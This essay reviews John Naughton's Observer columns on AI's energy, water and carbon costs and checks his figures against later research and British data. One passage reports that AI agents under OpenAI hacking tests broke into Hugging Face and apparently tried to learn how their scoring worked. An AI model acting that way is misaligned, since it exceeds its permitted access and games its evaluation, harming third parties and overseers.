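# John Naughton on the energy, water and environmental costs of AI

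## Who John Naughton is and what he has written on AI's physical costs

John Naughton is an academic and journalist who writes the technology column of *The Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper. Since early 2023 he has argued that artificial intelligence has large physical costs, in electricity, water and carbon emissions, and that public debate mostly leaves them out. He thinks these costs count against a future in which AI is everywhere. He makes most of this case in four columns from 2023 and 2024, with shorter remarks on his blog and elsewhere.

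The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge lists Naughton as a systems engineer, a co-founder of the centre and the chair of its advisory board. He is also Emeritus Professor of the Public Understanding of Technology at the Open University, and he runs a programme at Wolfson College, Cambridge, that brings working journalists to the university for a term of research. His books include *A Brief History of the Future* (2000), a history of the internet. He named his blog, Memex 1.1, after the memex, a system Vannevar Bush conceived for linking documents by association, which was an ancestor of hypertext and the web. He posts there three days a week and often reprints the opening of his latest column.

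### Data centres, training and inference

AI runs in data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Noone (2026) writes in *It's truly staggering* that they look like huge, low warehouses from outside. The servers draw electricity around the clock and turn practically all of it into heat, and they would soon fail if the heat weren't removed. The operator therefore pays for electricity both to run the servers and to cool them.

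AI makes both bills larger. A language model is a very long list of numbers, and a computer has to multiply and add billions of them to produce each word of an answer. The chips that do this perform thousands of calculations at once, which makes them fast but also very hot. Naughton (2023) put the price of one such component, Nvidia's H100 board, at £26,000 and added that a respectable system needs thousands of them. The figures come from his column about lobbying over the European Union's AI law, which he excerpted on his blog in *Wednesday 6 December, 2023*. Nvidia rates the most powerful version at up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them running at full power draw about seven megawatts, not counting cooling.

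Fans can cool ordinary servers, but operators of large AI data centres increasingly use liquid because it carries away far more heat than the same volume of air. Prospect's *The case against data centres is growing* attributes this to the size of the sites, though how tightly operators pack the chips matters at least as much. Some cooling systems shed heat by evaporating water, while newer ones circulate the same liquid in a closed loop.

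AI computing is either training, which produces a model, or inference, which happens each time the finished model answers a request. If training takes energy T and each answer takes q, the model has used T + nq after n answers, and inference makes up more than half of the total once n passes T/q. A popular model will pass that point, but one with few users may never reach it. This is why Bowdoin College, in a brief on AI's footprint written for its own campus, attributes the long-term burden to everyday use, although training gets more publicity. Inference also matters for Naughton because he objects to a future with an enormous n, "a world suffused with AI" in the words of one of his column headings.

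### The columns of 2023 and 2024

The first column, *ChatGPT isn't a great leap forward* (Naughton, 2023), appeared on 4 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its headline ends with "an expensive deal with the devil". Naughton compares ChatGPT with Eliza, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, unveiled in January 1966. Weizenbaum wrote Eliza to show that conversation between people and computers was bound to be superficial. Anyone who read the code could see how it worked, but people still took it seriously. Weizenbaum's secretary is said to have asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and he was appalled when some psychiatrists began to wonder aloud who still needed psychotherapists. Naughton sees people responding to ChatGPT in the same way, finding it magical even when they know it is a "stochastic parrot", the computer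 scientist Timnit Gebru's phrase for a program that strings words together by probability.

Naughton also takes the idea of the Faustian bargain from Weizenbaum. People get services that delight them and give up something in return, and if they later decide the trade was a bad one, "it will be too late". The line under the headline describes what they give up as the "human and environmental cost". The metaphor fits the environmental part rather well, because users see the answer on the screen but not the power station. The claim that it will be too late needs more argument. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but a government can tax, ration or close data centres, and that is surely easier than undoing the kind of habit of mind that worried Weizenbaum.

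Others made the environmental complaint before Naughton. Gebru's phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper she wrote with Emily Bender and colleagues, which warned about the energy used to train large models. Masley, in *A history of the data center panic*, also places AI's early environmental critics before ChatGPT, when the subject was still a niche interest. He is critical of them and thinks they helped to create a common wisdom that later contributed to the alarm. Naughton brought the complaint to the readers of a national newspaper just as millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time.

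His second column on the theme, *Misplaced fears of an 'evil' ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023), contrasted environmental damage with the fear of malevolent machines. In it, he first claimed that people are worrying about the wrong thing.

Naughton's fullest statement came in December 2023, in *A world suffused with AI probably wouldn't be good for us – or the planet*, where he gave figures for AI's electricity use and emissions and discussed carbon offsets and corporate secrecy. The column also ran under a stronger headline, *Why AI is a disaster for the climate*, which drops the "probably" and describes the present rather than a possible future. Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so it would be unfair to hold Naughton to the stronger one.

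The hedged version makes good sense as a reply to a story Naughton had attacked before. His earlier column *Media credulity and AI hype* summed up the technology giants' story that AI may have glitches along the way but on balance "will be good for humanity", and that its progress is "unstoppable" anyway. In 2019 or 2020 a critic of that story would have talked mostly about bias and surveillance. By the end of 2023 Naughton had added environmental harm to those concerns.

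The last of the four, *AI's craving for data is matched only by a runaway thirst for water and energy* (2024), attacks the idea that digital technology is weightless. Naughton called for legislation and pointed readers to the researcher Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021). Crawford's book treats AI as an extractive industry or, in Bowdoin College's summary, a planetary system that takes energy, labour, minerals and data. On this view, a chatbot depends on mining and on the people who label its data, as well as on electricity.

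Others have since made much the same complaint. The Financial Times' *Stopping the great AI energy squeeze will need more than data centres* argues that because people call the internet and AI a "cloud", politicians and voters overlook the power lines, undersea cables and buildings that make it work. Tax Research UK's *AI is draining our energy* (2026) opens by declaring that AI is "not virtual, clean, or weightless". These points are true and worth making to anyone who has never thought about where a chatbot's answers come from, but steel, hospitals and newspapers have physical footprints too. Criticising the metaphor doesn't help settle how big AI's footprint is or what people get in exchange, which is what remains to be argued once everyone agrees that the footprint exists.

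Naughton's blog posts from the spring of 2024 may explain why he favours legislation over pressing companies to behave better. In *Wednesday 3 April, 2024* and the posts just before it, Naughton (2024) recommended an essay by Brett Christophers of Uppsala University and said he had long wanted a theory of "incompetent systems", meaning systems that cannot fix themselves. Christophers's example is energy, where investors in wind and solar power expect to earn around 5 to 8 per cent, while the big American oil and gas companies usually want at least 15 per cent from a new project and so do not invest in renewables. Naughton did not apply this to AI in that post, but the argument would presumably imply that companies racing to build data centres will not restrain themselves for the climate's sake, and that someone outside the race has to restrain them. In the same run of posts he wrote an obituary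 of the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, whom he credited with alerting him to "the political economy of the technology". Naughton considers who owns the technology and who pays for it in most of his writing about AI.

Naughton also treated the evidence casually in the 3 April post. Commenting on a chart about MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge across 57 subjects, he remarked that powerful models were proliferating and that carbon dioxide emissions and water consumption were "increasing proportionately". This was a passing remark on a blog, but it assumed a relationship that has to be measured and can't be inferred from test scores. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in the energy they took to train, and a model that millions of people use every day uses far more energy than one that sits idle.

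### After 2024

Naughton has made at least one later statement on the subject outside his column, in a University of Cambridge announcement of a Minderoo Centre report on the technology industry's growing demand for energy. The announcement describes 2040 as 15 years away, so it dates from about 2025. In it Naughton says that every megawatt for AI data centres will be "a megawatt unavailable for housing or manufacturing", and he asks governments to be honest with the public about the trade-off. His columns were mainly about harm to the planet, whereas this statement is about the effect on people waiting for new homes and factories waiting for grid connections. The claim holds best where the supply of power is fixed, at least for the next few years. It is weaker where a data centre's owner pays for new generation that nobody would otherwise have built.

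He still writes his *Observer* column and still covers AI in it. *Monday 19 October, 2026* (Naughton, 2026) introduces his latest column, on why women increasingly see AI as "mansplaining on a global scale". No column of his from 2025 or 2026 on AI's environmental costs has been found, so his case in *The Observer* dates from 2023 and 2024. Both data centres and studies of them have multiplied since then.

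### Existential risk as a diversion

Naughton argues that talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, diverts attention from harms that AI is doing now. He doesn't set out his premises formally in his columns, but his reasoning might be reconstructed as follows. The public and its lawmakers can attend to only so many worries about AI, and stories about machines with evil intentions take up a large share of that attention. These stories are misplaced, since a chatbot has no such intentions. Meanwhile, AI's electricity use, water use and emissions are real, and few people look into them.

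Writers are still making this argument. In *Why we need a "kill-switch" for Shrimp Jesus*, which introduces a series on British data centres, Alexander and Grunewald (2026) promise to explain why the conversation about "controlling AI" keeps missing "the most concrete harm". Their kill-switch is meant for silly AI-generated pictures, not rogue robots, during a heatwave when Londoners have been told to take shorter showers.

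Both worries can be valid at once, because how much water a data centre uses and whether some future system might escape human control are separate questions. Even if Naughton is right about all the environmental costs, that is no reason to think existential risk is small. His complaint is about how people divide their attention, and it depends on whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other.

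In early 2023 it was plausible that talk of extinction was crowding out concern about AI's environmental costs, but that is harder to believe now. In an NBC News poll that Noone cites, 69 per cent of respondents in the United States would oppose an AI data centre in their neighbourhood. Dumitriu (2026), who thinks the backlash is misguided, reports in *Will data centres drink us dry?* that Britain's Green Party wants a moratorium on new data centres, largely because of water, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed legislation for a national moratorium in the United States. Sanders evidently worries about superintelligent AI too, since he is also a sponsor of a bill to ban it, as the magazine *Reason* reported in November 2026. Masley, by contrast, calls AI risk "real and serious" but thinks the alarm about data centres is a panic. Concern about data centres has grown a great deal while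 the talk of extinction continued, which one would not expect if that talk were crowding it out. This does not prove that the environmental costs get as much attention as they deserve, or that they would not have got more if nobody had ever talked about extinction.

The word "evil" is a further difficulty. Many people who worry about existential risk fear that a capable system will pursue a badly chosen goal by means nobody intended, and they don't think it will be malevolent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In his blog post *Friday 6 November, 2026*, Naughton (2026) recommended Erik Larson's analysis of the affair as the best overview he had seen. Larson wants investigators to begin with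 technical questions, such as what objective the system had and which tools and permissions it could use. That is consistent with what Naughton wrote in 2023 about imaginary malevolence. But the break-in happened whether or not anything evil was behind it, and a safety researcher would begin with roughly the same questions.

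## Electricity and carbon: Naughton's figures and what is known now

Naughton took the figures in his December 2023 column about a world suffused with AI from two studies. He used a 2019 paper for the carbon emissions from training a model and a November 2023 paper for the energy that finished models use to answer requests. He also stated that training is much more carbon-intensive than use. The numbers he quotes are in the papers, but he attached two of them to the wrong models. His carbon figure for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, is for a far bigger computation, and his break-even figure for a large model is for the smallest model in its family.

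### The 300,000 kilograms

According to the column, the 2019 study put the emissions from training a model "such as GPT-2" at about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, equivalent to 125 round trips between New York and Beijing. For that study, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum ran several language models for up to a day each and sampled the power the processors drew. They multiplied this by the full training times reported by the models' makers, added 58 per cent for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity to carbon dioxide at the average rate for American electricity. Their largest result was 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, which is evidently the source of the column's 300,000 kg.

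Those 284 tonnes are for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of designs for a model and keeps the ones that do best. Training the standard version of the same translation model once, without a search, emitted 192 pounds (87 kg). The paper also discusses GPT-2 but gives no carbon figure for it, because it ran on Google's own chips, whose power draw was not public. The mistake is easy to make, though, because a summary on the paper's first page lists the search under "Training one model".

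Strubell and colleagues report that training GPT-2 took 32 chips for a week, and Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, measured chips of that generation at an average of 283 watts each. With the overheads and conversion rate of 2019, these figures give a rough estimate of one tonne of emissions, some 300 times less than Naughton's figure. The estimate leaves out any failed attempts before the final run. The comparison with flights refers to 125 seats, not 125 aircraft, because dividing 300,000 kg by 125 gives 2.4 tonnes a trip, which can only be one passenger's share.

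The 284-tonne estimate was much too high even for the search. Patterson and colleagues rechecked it with the Google researchers who had run the search. Those researchers had tested their candidate designs on a small stand-in model, with an eighth of the data in each training step, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size tests. Correcting this mistake reduces the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes. Using figures for Google's own chips and data centre, which were more efficient than the American average, reduces it further to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the first estimate. Most of the people behind the revision worked for Google, which has an obvious interest in a low number, but they also had the records, and they thank Strubell for her suggestions. They complain that the popular press had mistaken the emissions from the search for those from training one model.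 Their paper had been out for more than two and a half years when Naughton repeated the error.

Training still uses a lot of electricity and emits a lot of carbon. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Naughton's figure for GPT-2 would be too low for GPT-3.

### Eighty-eight models and a break-even point

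In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) measured the energy that models use after training. They tested 88 models, most specialised for one of ten tasks and eight general-purpose. They gave each specialised model 1,000 requests from each of three datasets, repeated every set ten times, and recorded the electricity used by a machine rented from Amazon in Oregon.

The task mattered more than the size of the model. Sorting a text into a category took 0.002 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 1,000 requests on average and classifying an image took 0.007. Generating text took 0.047, summarising 0.049 and captioning an image 0.063. Generating images took 2.9 kWh, more than 1,400 times as much as sorting text. The image generators differed so widely among themselves that their average is a poor guide. The worst needed 11.49 kWh for 1,000 pictures, or about half a phone charge per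 picture. (An earlier version of the paper used a lower figure for charging a phone, on which each picture would cost nearly a full charge.)

These measurements are useful for comparing tasks but a poor basis for estimating how much energy ChatGPT uses. In the text-generation test, each model produced only ten tokens, or word fragments, per request, far fewer than a chatbot's usual answer. But the models handled requests one at a time, which uses more energy per request than handling many together, as commercial services do.

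Luccioni and colleagues were most struck by how much more carbon general-purpose models emit than specialised ones when doing a narrow job. A small model built to judge whether a review is favourable emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 requests, while a general-purpose model emitted 4.67 grams for the same kind of work. If companies replace small specialised programs in search engines and navigation with large general ones, energy use rises even if people's requests stay the same.

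They also worked out how many requests it takes for using a model to consume as much energy as training it did, which is T/q in the previous section. They did this for four versions of BLOOMz, an openly available model. Each version's name gives its size in parameters, the numbers that make up a model. The last column of the table below is based on the 100 million users in Naughton's article, at one request each per day.

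| Model | Training, with fine-tuning (kWh) | Per request (kWh) | Requests to break even | Days at 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz-560M | 11,048 | 0.000054 | 204.6 million | 2.0 |
| BLOOMz-1B | 18,133 | 0.000062 | 292.5 million | 2.9 |
| BLOOMz-3B | 28,876 | 0.000073 | 395.6 million | 4.0 |
| BLOOMz-7B | 59,257 | 0.0001 | 592.6 million | 5.9 |

Naughton gave the figure of 204.5 million requests for "one of the larger models", but it belongs to the smallest of the four. The error hardly affects his argument, because 100 million people would make that many requests in about two days and reach the largest model's figure in about six.

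ChatGPT ran on a much bigger model than any of these, but bigger models also use more energy per request. The original full-size BLOOM had almost exactly as many parameters as GPT-3 and used about 0.004 kWh per request. At that rate, about 320 million requests, a little over three days' worth, would use as much energy as training GPT-3 did. Luccioni and colleagues assumed only 10 million users a day and still expected the energy used by requests to exceed the energy used in training within weeks or months.

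Naughton had a source for the statement that training is much more carbon-intensive than use. Luccioni and colleagues write that training "remains orders of magnitude more" intensive than inference. They are right about one training run compared with one request, but the statement is wrong about where a popular model's emissions come from. Google attributed 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy to inference, and Amazon has put inference at 80 to 90 per cent of demand for machine-learning computing in the cloud. Meta reported only about a third, so the split depends on the company. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) cites a more extreme estimate, by Chien and coauthors, that a language model answering as many requests as a search engine would use 1,386 times GPT-3's training energy.

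The correction strengthens Naughton's argument. Companies train a model once, but the total electricity used to run it grows with every request, and people would make a great many requests in a world full of AI.

### Energy per request since 2023

When Naughton wrote, the usual estimate for a ChatGPT request was about 3 watt-hours (Wh), a guess based on chip specifications and assumptions about the length of answers. Google has since published a measurement for its chatbot, Gemini. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh, and idle standby machines and the data centre's overheads for about 0.02 Wh each. The total was 33 times lower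 than a year earlier, mostly because the models had become more efficient.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar figure for ChatGPT, 0.34 Wh, without explaining how it was calculated. The research group Epoch AI had independently estimated 0.3 Wh, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

Google's estimate is careful, but it excludes training, the networks outside the data centre and all requests for pictures or video. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is a sensible measure of a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give total energy use. The carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is reduced to account for the clean power Google buys. At the average carbon intensity of the grids that supply its data centres, the electricity alone would produce about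 0.08 grams.

Harder requests use far more electricity. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) tested models that anyone can download on AIME, a mathematics competition. For those that scored above 80 per cent, the chips used 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and hardware.

Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, use still more electricity. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated his own consumption as a heavy user of Anthropic's Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison summarised the estimate, saying that a day's work used about as much electricity as 4,400 typical queries, or one run of a dishwasher. This is one enthusiast's calculation, not a measurement by Anthropic, but it reflects how programmers now work much better than an estimate for a single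 chatbot question does.

### One person's share

In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at the website Our World in Data, tells people who feel guilty about using chatbots to stop worrying. She deliberately starts from the old figure of 3 Wh per prompt. Britain generates about 12,000 Wh of electricity per person per day, so ten prompts a day add roughly 0.2 per cent. At 3 grams of carbon dioxide each, they add 11 kg a year to a British footprint of about 7 tonnes. With the newer figure of 0.3 Wh, the electricity share falls to a tenth of that. Masley's *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* includes training and hardware manufacture and still puts an average prompt below 1/150,000th of an American's daily emissions.

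A reader commenting on Ritchie's article objected that the same argument would excuse fast fashion, since each purchase is small and the harm comes from everyone buying. I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because people's total footprints add up along with the small amounts. If everyone in Britain sent ten prompts a day at 3 Wh each, text chat would use about 0.2 per cent of the country's electricity, the same share as for each person.

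Ritchie's reply therefore seriously weakens Naughton's claim of a Faustian bargain, because the environmental impact of asking a chatbot a few questions a day is tiny. The reply doesn't address his claim about a world suffused with AI. Ritchie excludes heavy users of video and says outright that AI's total demand is a problem. Transformer's *We’re getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* likewise calls individual use "a rounding error" and the combined total the more sensible concern.

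Couch's estimate shows a large gap between the two cases. At 0.3 Wh each, his 4,400 queries use about 1.3 kWh, or 11 per cent of a Briton's daily share of electricity. If everyone in Britain used an agent that heavily, the country would need about a tenth more electricity at present efficiency.

### Why total demand rises anyway

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the best-known estimates of data centres' total electricity use. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kWh) in 2025. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Their demand grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and demand from data centres that focus on AI grew by 50 per cent. Overall electricity demand grew by 3 per cent,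 according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks driving*. Most of the 485 TWh still has nothing to do with chatbots. At 0.24 Wh a prompt, that much electricity would power nearly 700 prompts a day for every person alive.

The agency also reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* remarks that the reassuring numbers for single prompts seem hard to reconcile with the size of the total. They can both be true, because total energy is the number of requests multiplied by the average energy of each. If the average falls tenfold while requests rise twentyfold, the total doubles.

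The average energy per request can also rise while each kind of task uses less energy, because people move to more demanding tasks. The IEA estimates that generating video, long reasoning and agent work can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Suppose one request in a hundred goes to an agent and uses 1,000 times as much energy as each of the other 99, which are simple prompts. The average is then about eleven times the energy of a simple prompt, but the median is unchanged. A company could therefore truthfully report a falling median every year while its electricity bill rose.

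Greater efficiency may encourage more use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox after William Stanley Jevons's observation about coal and steam engines. A commenter whom Willison quotes gives the example of screens, which became so efficient that burger bars now use them for price lists that used to be on paper. But Patterson and colleagues cite a study in *Science* which found that data centres' energy use rose by only 6 per cent in the decade after 2010, while their computing capacity rose by 550 per cent. Efficiency kept up with demand for most of the 2010s but no longer does, and whether it will again depends on how fast agents and video spread.

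According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, but more than 20 per cent of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's. Our World in Data also shows an alternative estimate of 788 TWh for 2025, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

The IEA expects data centres' carbon emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity. AI's share is harder to isolate. eWeek's *AI Surge in 2025 Generated As Much CO2 As NYC* reports an estimate by the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries-Gao that it could reach 80 million tonnes for 2025, more than 8 per cent of aviation's emissions. The headline has "generated" where the estimate has "could reach", so 80 million is best read as a high estimate. These totals are too large to ignore,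 but Naughton's "disaster for the climate" headline is hard to defend on them.

### The British government's estimate

An official British forecast of AI's carbon emissions was far too low. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) forecast that AI computing would emit between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, less than 0.05 per cent of the national total. Gabbatiss (2026) examined that forecast in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, for the climate website Carbon Brief. The upper figure assumed 11.2 gigawatts of AI data centres, which implied that their electricity would emit less than 2 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. The government's target for the grid in 2030 is 50 grams. If those data centres ran at 90 per cent of capacity on a grid that met the target, they would emit about 4.4 million tonnes a year,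 some 30 times the department's upper figure.

The department deleted the assessment after Carbon Brief got in touch. Its replacement, in DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), puts emissions at 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of the country's projected total. The old figure of 0.142 million tonnes covered only one year, so comparing it directly with 123 million gives a misleading increase of almost 900-fold. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* adjusts for the different periods and puts the increase at about 100-fold. A forecast that far off stood for about nine months, which supports Naughton's complaint that few people look into these costs.

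According to the corrected document, energy per ChatGPT prompt has fallen tenfold since 2023. In the department's model, emissions depend mainly on how fast AI use grows and how quickly the grid gets cleaner. They are highest in the scenario with the most computing, in which the country also misses its 2050 climate target.

Independent estimates are higher. In its central case, CETEx's *UK Data Centres* (2026) estimates that all data centres, not only those used for AI, would emit about 12 million tonnes a year by 2035. That is roughly the yearly average in the government's highest scenario, and it would add about 3 per cent to Britain's 2024 emissions. With heavy use of gas, CETEx's estimate rises to 37 million tonnes. Gabbatiss reports that some British developers have already turned to private gas supplies because they could not get a connection to the public grid.

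## Water use, climate pledges and what companies disclose

In his December 2023 column, Naughton called the AI industry "extraordinarily coy" about its emissions and accused it of "using offsets and other wheezes to mime carbon neutrality". Google and Microsoft were already publishing yearly emissions totals, but outsiders could not tell how much came from AI. In 2024 he made the same complaint about water, where the companies' figures depend even more on what they choose to count.

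### One request, several amounts of water

A data centre returns some of the water it withdraws from a source and consumes the rest, mostly through evaporation. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google consumes 80 per cent of what it withdraws. They count only consumption, because evaporated water is no longer available locally, and only direct use, which is the water that cools the data centre. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. At that rate, the median Gemini text prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops.

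Power stations also use water, and Masley adds this indirect use in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*. Using the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's average for American data centres, 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, he calculates a total of 1.62 millilitres per prompt. He rounded the energy per prompt up to 0.3 watt-hours. With Google's own figure of 0.24, the total is about 1.34 millilitres.

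| Boundary | Water per prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct consumption (Google's figure) | 0.26 mL |
| Direct withdrawal | about 0.33 mL |
| Direct and indirect consumption | about 1.34 mL |

Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, told The Verge that Google was "just hiding the critical information", which PC Gamer quoted in *They're just hiding the critical information*. That seems unfair, since Google's paper says plainly that it covers cooling water. But Google also compared its five drops with an estimate from Ren's research of up to 50 millilitres, which included water used by power stations. Even Masley, who defends Google on most points, calls this comparison misleading. Ren's average for American data centres was 16.9 millilitres, so the like-for-like difference is about thirteenfold, while Google's comparison implies nearly two-hundredfold. The amount is tiny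 with or without the power stations, since an average American's way of life consumes about 1,600 litres a day, more than a million times as much.

The two kinds of water usually come from different places. Adding them gives a fair total for the product, but people who live near a data centre need to know how much water that site uses directly.

### Where and when data centres use water

Data centres' water use looks almost trivial as a share of the national total. Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's estimate that all American data centres accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023. Ingram (2025), in *Does AI use a lot of energy and water?*, at first distrusted Google's numbers but later suggested that people should complain about golf courses instead.

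England has better local evidence than most places, because the Environment Agency matched a government list of data centres to water meter readings. Its *Water resources data and modelling technical report* (2026) reports a total of 1,125 megalitres (millions of litres) for about 200 sites in the year to March 2025. The agency calls this consumption, although meters also count water that later goes down the drain. Roughly 100 more sites had no usable readings. The agency estimates that including them would bring the total to between 1,760 and 3,530 megalitres, still under 1 per cent of the mains water taken by non-household customers.

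The location is more worrying than the total. Sites in the South East, which is already short of water, took 83 per cent of the metered amount, and their use rose by 170 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Demand also peaks in summer, which the agency attributes to hybrid cooling systems that use air for most of the year and switch to water in hot weather. A site that needed cooling water on only 30 days a year would use about twelve times its average daily amount on those days, when reservoirs are low and gardeners are using more water. The fact-checking charity Full Fact corrected press coverage that confused peak demand with the average, which the trade association Water UK puts at 6.6 million litres a day.

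*Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand* (Alexander, 2026) reports a separate analysis of the same data, in which six users took 65 per cent of the water. The industry's trade body, techUK (2025), had surveyed 73 sites and emphasised that 64 per cent of them used 10 million litres a year or less. As with Google's median prompt, the typical figure is a poor guide to the total. According to Computer Weekly's *TechUK report on datacentre water usage habits criticised*, the campaign group Foxglove called the survey "dodgy and misleading", partly because operators reported their own figures anonymously. The meter readings don't depend on such self-reporting.

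New sites could use much more water. Affinity Water, which supplies the area between Slough and west London, told Parliament that one proposal was for 21 megalitres a day, enough for about 147,000 people. Over a year, that would be nearly seven times the metered total for all 200 existing sites. Developers may ask for more than they end up using, but the water company still has to decide whether it can supply them.

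A big site's water use depends mostly on its cooling. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, gives estimates for Elsham Tech Park, a planned one-gigawatt site in Lincolnshire. With dry coolers, which blow outside air over a closed loop, it would use about 14 megalitres a year, including water for its offices. With evaporative cooling, it would use about 2,017 megalitres a year, well over the metered total for England.

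Saving water can increase electricity use, though. *Imperial College additional evidence* warns that air conditioning can raise a data centre's energy use by as much as a third. For each kilowatt-hour the data centre used before, generating the extra third would consume about 1.5 litres of water at the American average, more than the 1.15 litres Google's cooling consumes now. In this extreme case, total water consumption would rise even though the data centre itself used almost none. The change might still be worthwhile if the power station is somewhere wet. Elsham's developer expects dry coolers alone to cool its AI chips for 99 per cent of the year, so its increase in electricity use should be far smaller.

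### The case that the alarm is overdone

British campaigners often cite a forecast shortfall of nearly 5 billion litres of water a day by the 2050s, a figure that also appears in the UK government's *Water use in data centre and AI report*. Adshead checked the underlying data and found that the shortfall assumes water companies do nothing, whereas their final plans show a surplus. The Environment Agency agrees that doing nothing is not a realistic worst case. Its "reasonable worst-case" scenario still has a deficit of almost 2 billion litres a day in 2055, even if the companies deliver every planned supply scheme on time.

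These forecasts all make little allowance for new data centres, because nobody knows where developers will build them or how they will cool them. Neither the shortfall nor the surplus is therefore evidence of whether the country will have enough water for them.

Dumitriu thinks Britain should worry less about data centres and more about its failure to build a large reservoir in 30 years. More than half of the shortfall of 5 billion litres a day comes from legal limits on what water companies may take from rivers and groundwater. For AI, he deliberately assumes high water use, with four extra gigawatts running constantly at full capacity and using 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. That would take 144 million litres a day, or 2.9 per cent of the shortfall. He also found that the campaign group Global Action Plan had compared a year's water use with a day's shortage. It claimed that one proposed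 site would account for 8 per cent of the East of England's shortfall, but the correct figure was less than 0.1 per cent.

Dumitriu is right about what causes the long-term shortage, but a reservoir takes far longer to build than a data centre. The agency warns that demand may arrive before major new supplies, and some water companies have already refused data centres' applications. Thames Water found in November 2025 that its network could not serve Amazon's planned site at Didcot, which will now have its own water treatment plant. Dumitriu's 144 million litres would also be about 5 per cent of England's current non-household use, and the local share would be higher if developers kept building in the South East.

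Naughton's claim that companies are coy is easier to support. Adshead looked up the ten largest British projects and found water figures attached to only one planning application, Elsham's. Planning rules don't require these figures until a late stage, so most developers had left them out.

### Offsets and pledges

Google also promises to replenish more fresh water than it consumes. According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, the company replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78 per cent of its consumption. But water replenished in one river basin, for example by restoring a wetland, doesn't help towns in another.

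Carbon offsets don't have that problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But the buyer can rarely be sure that the cut would not have happened anyway. If a company pays a landowner to spare trees he never meant to fell, it has cancelled none of its emissions. Google used offsets for years to call its operations carbon neutral, then disclosed in its 2024 environmental report that it had stopped doing so from 2023. Google was therefore already giving up the practice when Naughton attacked it, although the public did not find out until the following summer.

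Google aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030 and reach net zero across its operations and supply chain, according to ESG Dive. Meta also set a net zero target for 2030. Microsoft promised in 2020 to be "carbon negative" by 2030, removing more carbon than it emits, and Amazon aims to reach net zero by 2040.

The first big reversals became public in mid-2024, when Microsoft reported emissions 29 per cent above 2020 and Google 48 per cent above 2019. Naughton criticised offsets before either report appeared, and no column of his on the pledges themselves has been found. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Bloomberg that the company had announced its "carbon moonshot" before "the explosion in artificial intelligence", as quoted in MIT Technology Review.

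By 2025 Google's emissions were 81 per cent above their 2019 level. To keep its climate pledge, the company would have to cut them by more than 70 per cent in five years. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, has conceded that "the demand may slow us down", according to DW.

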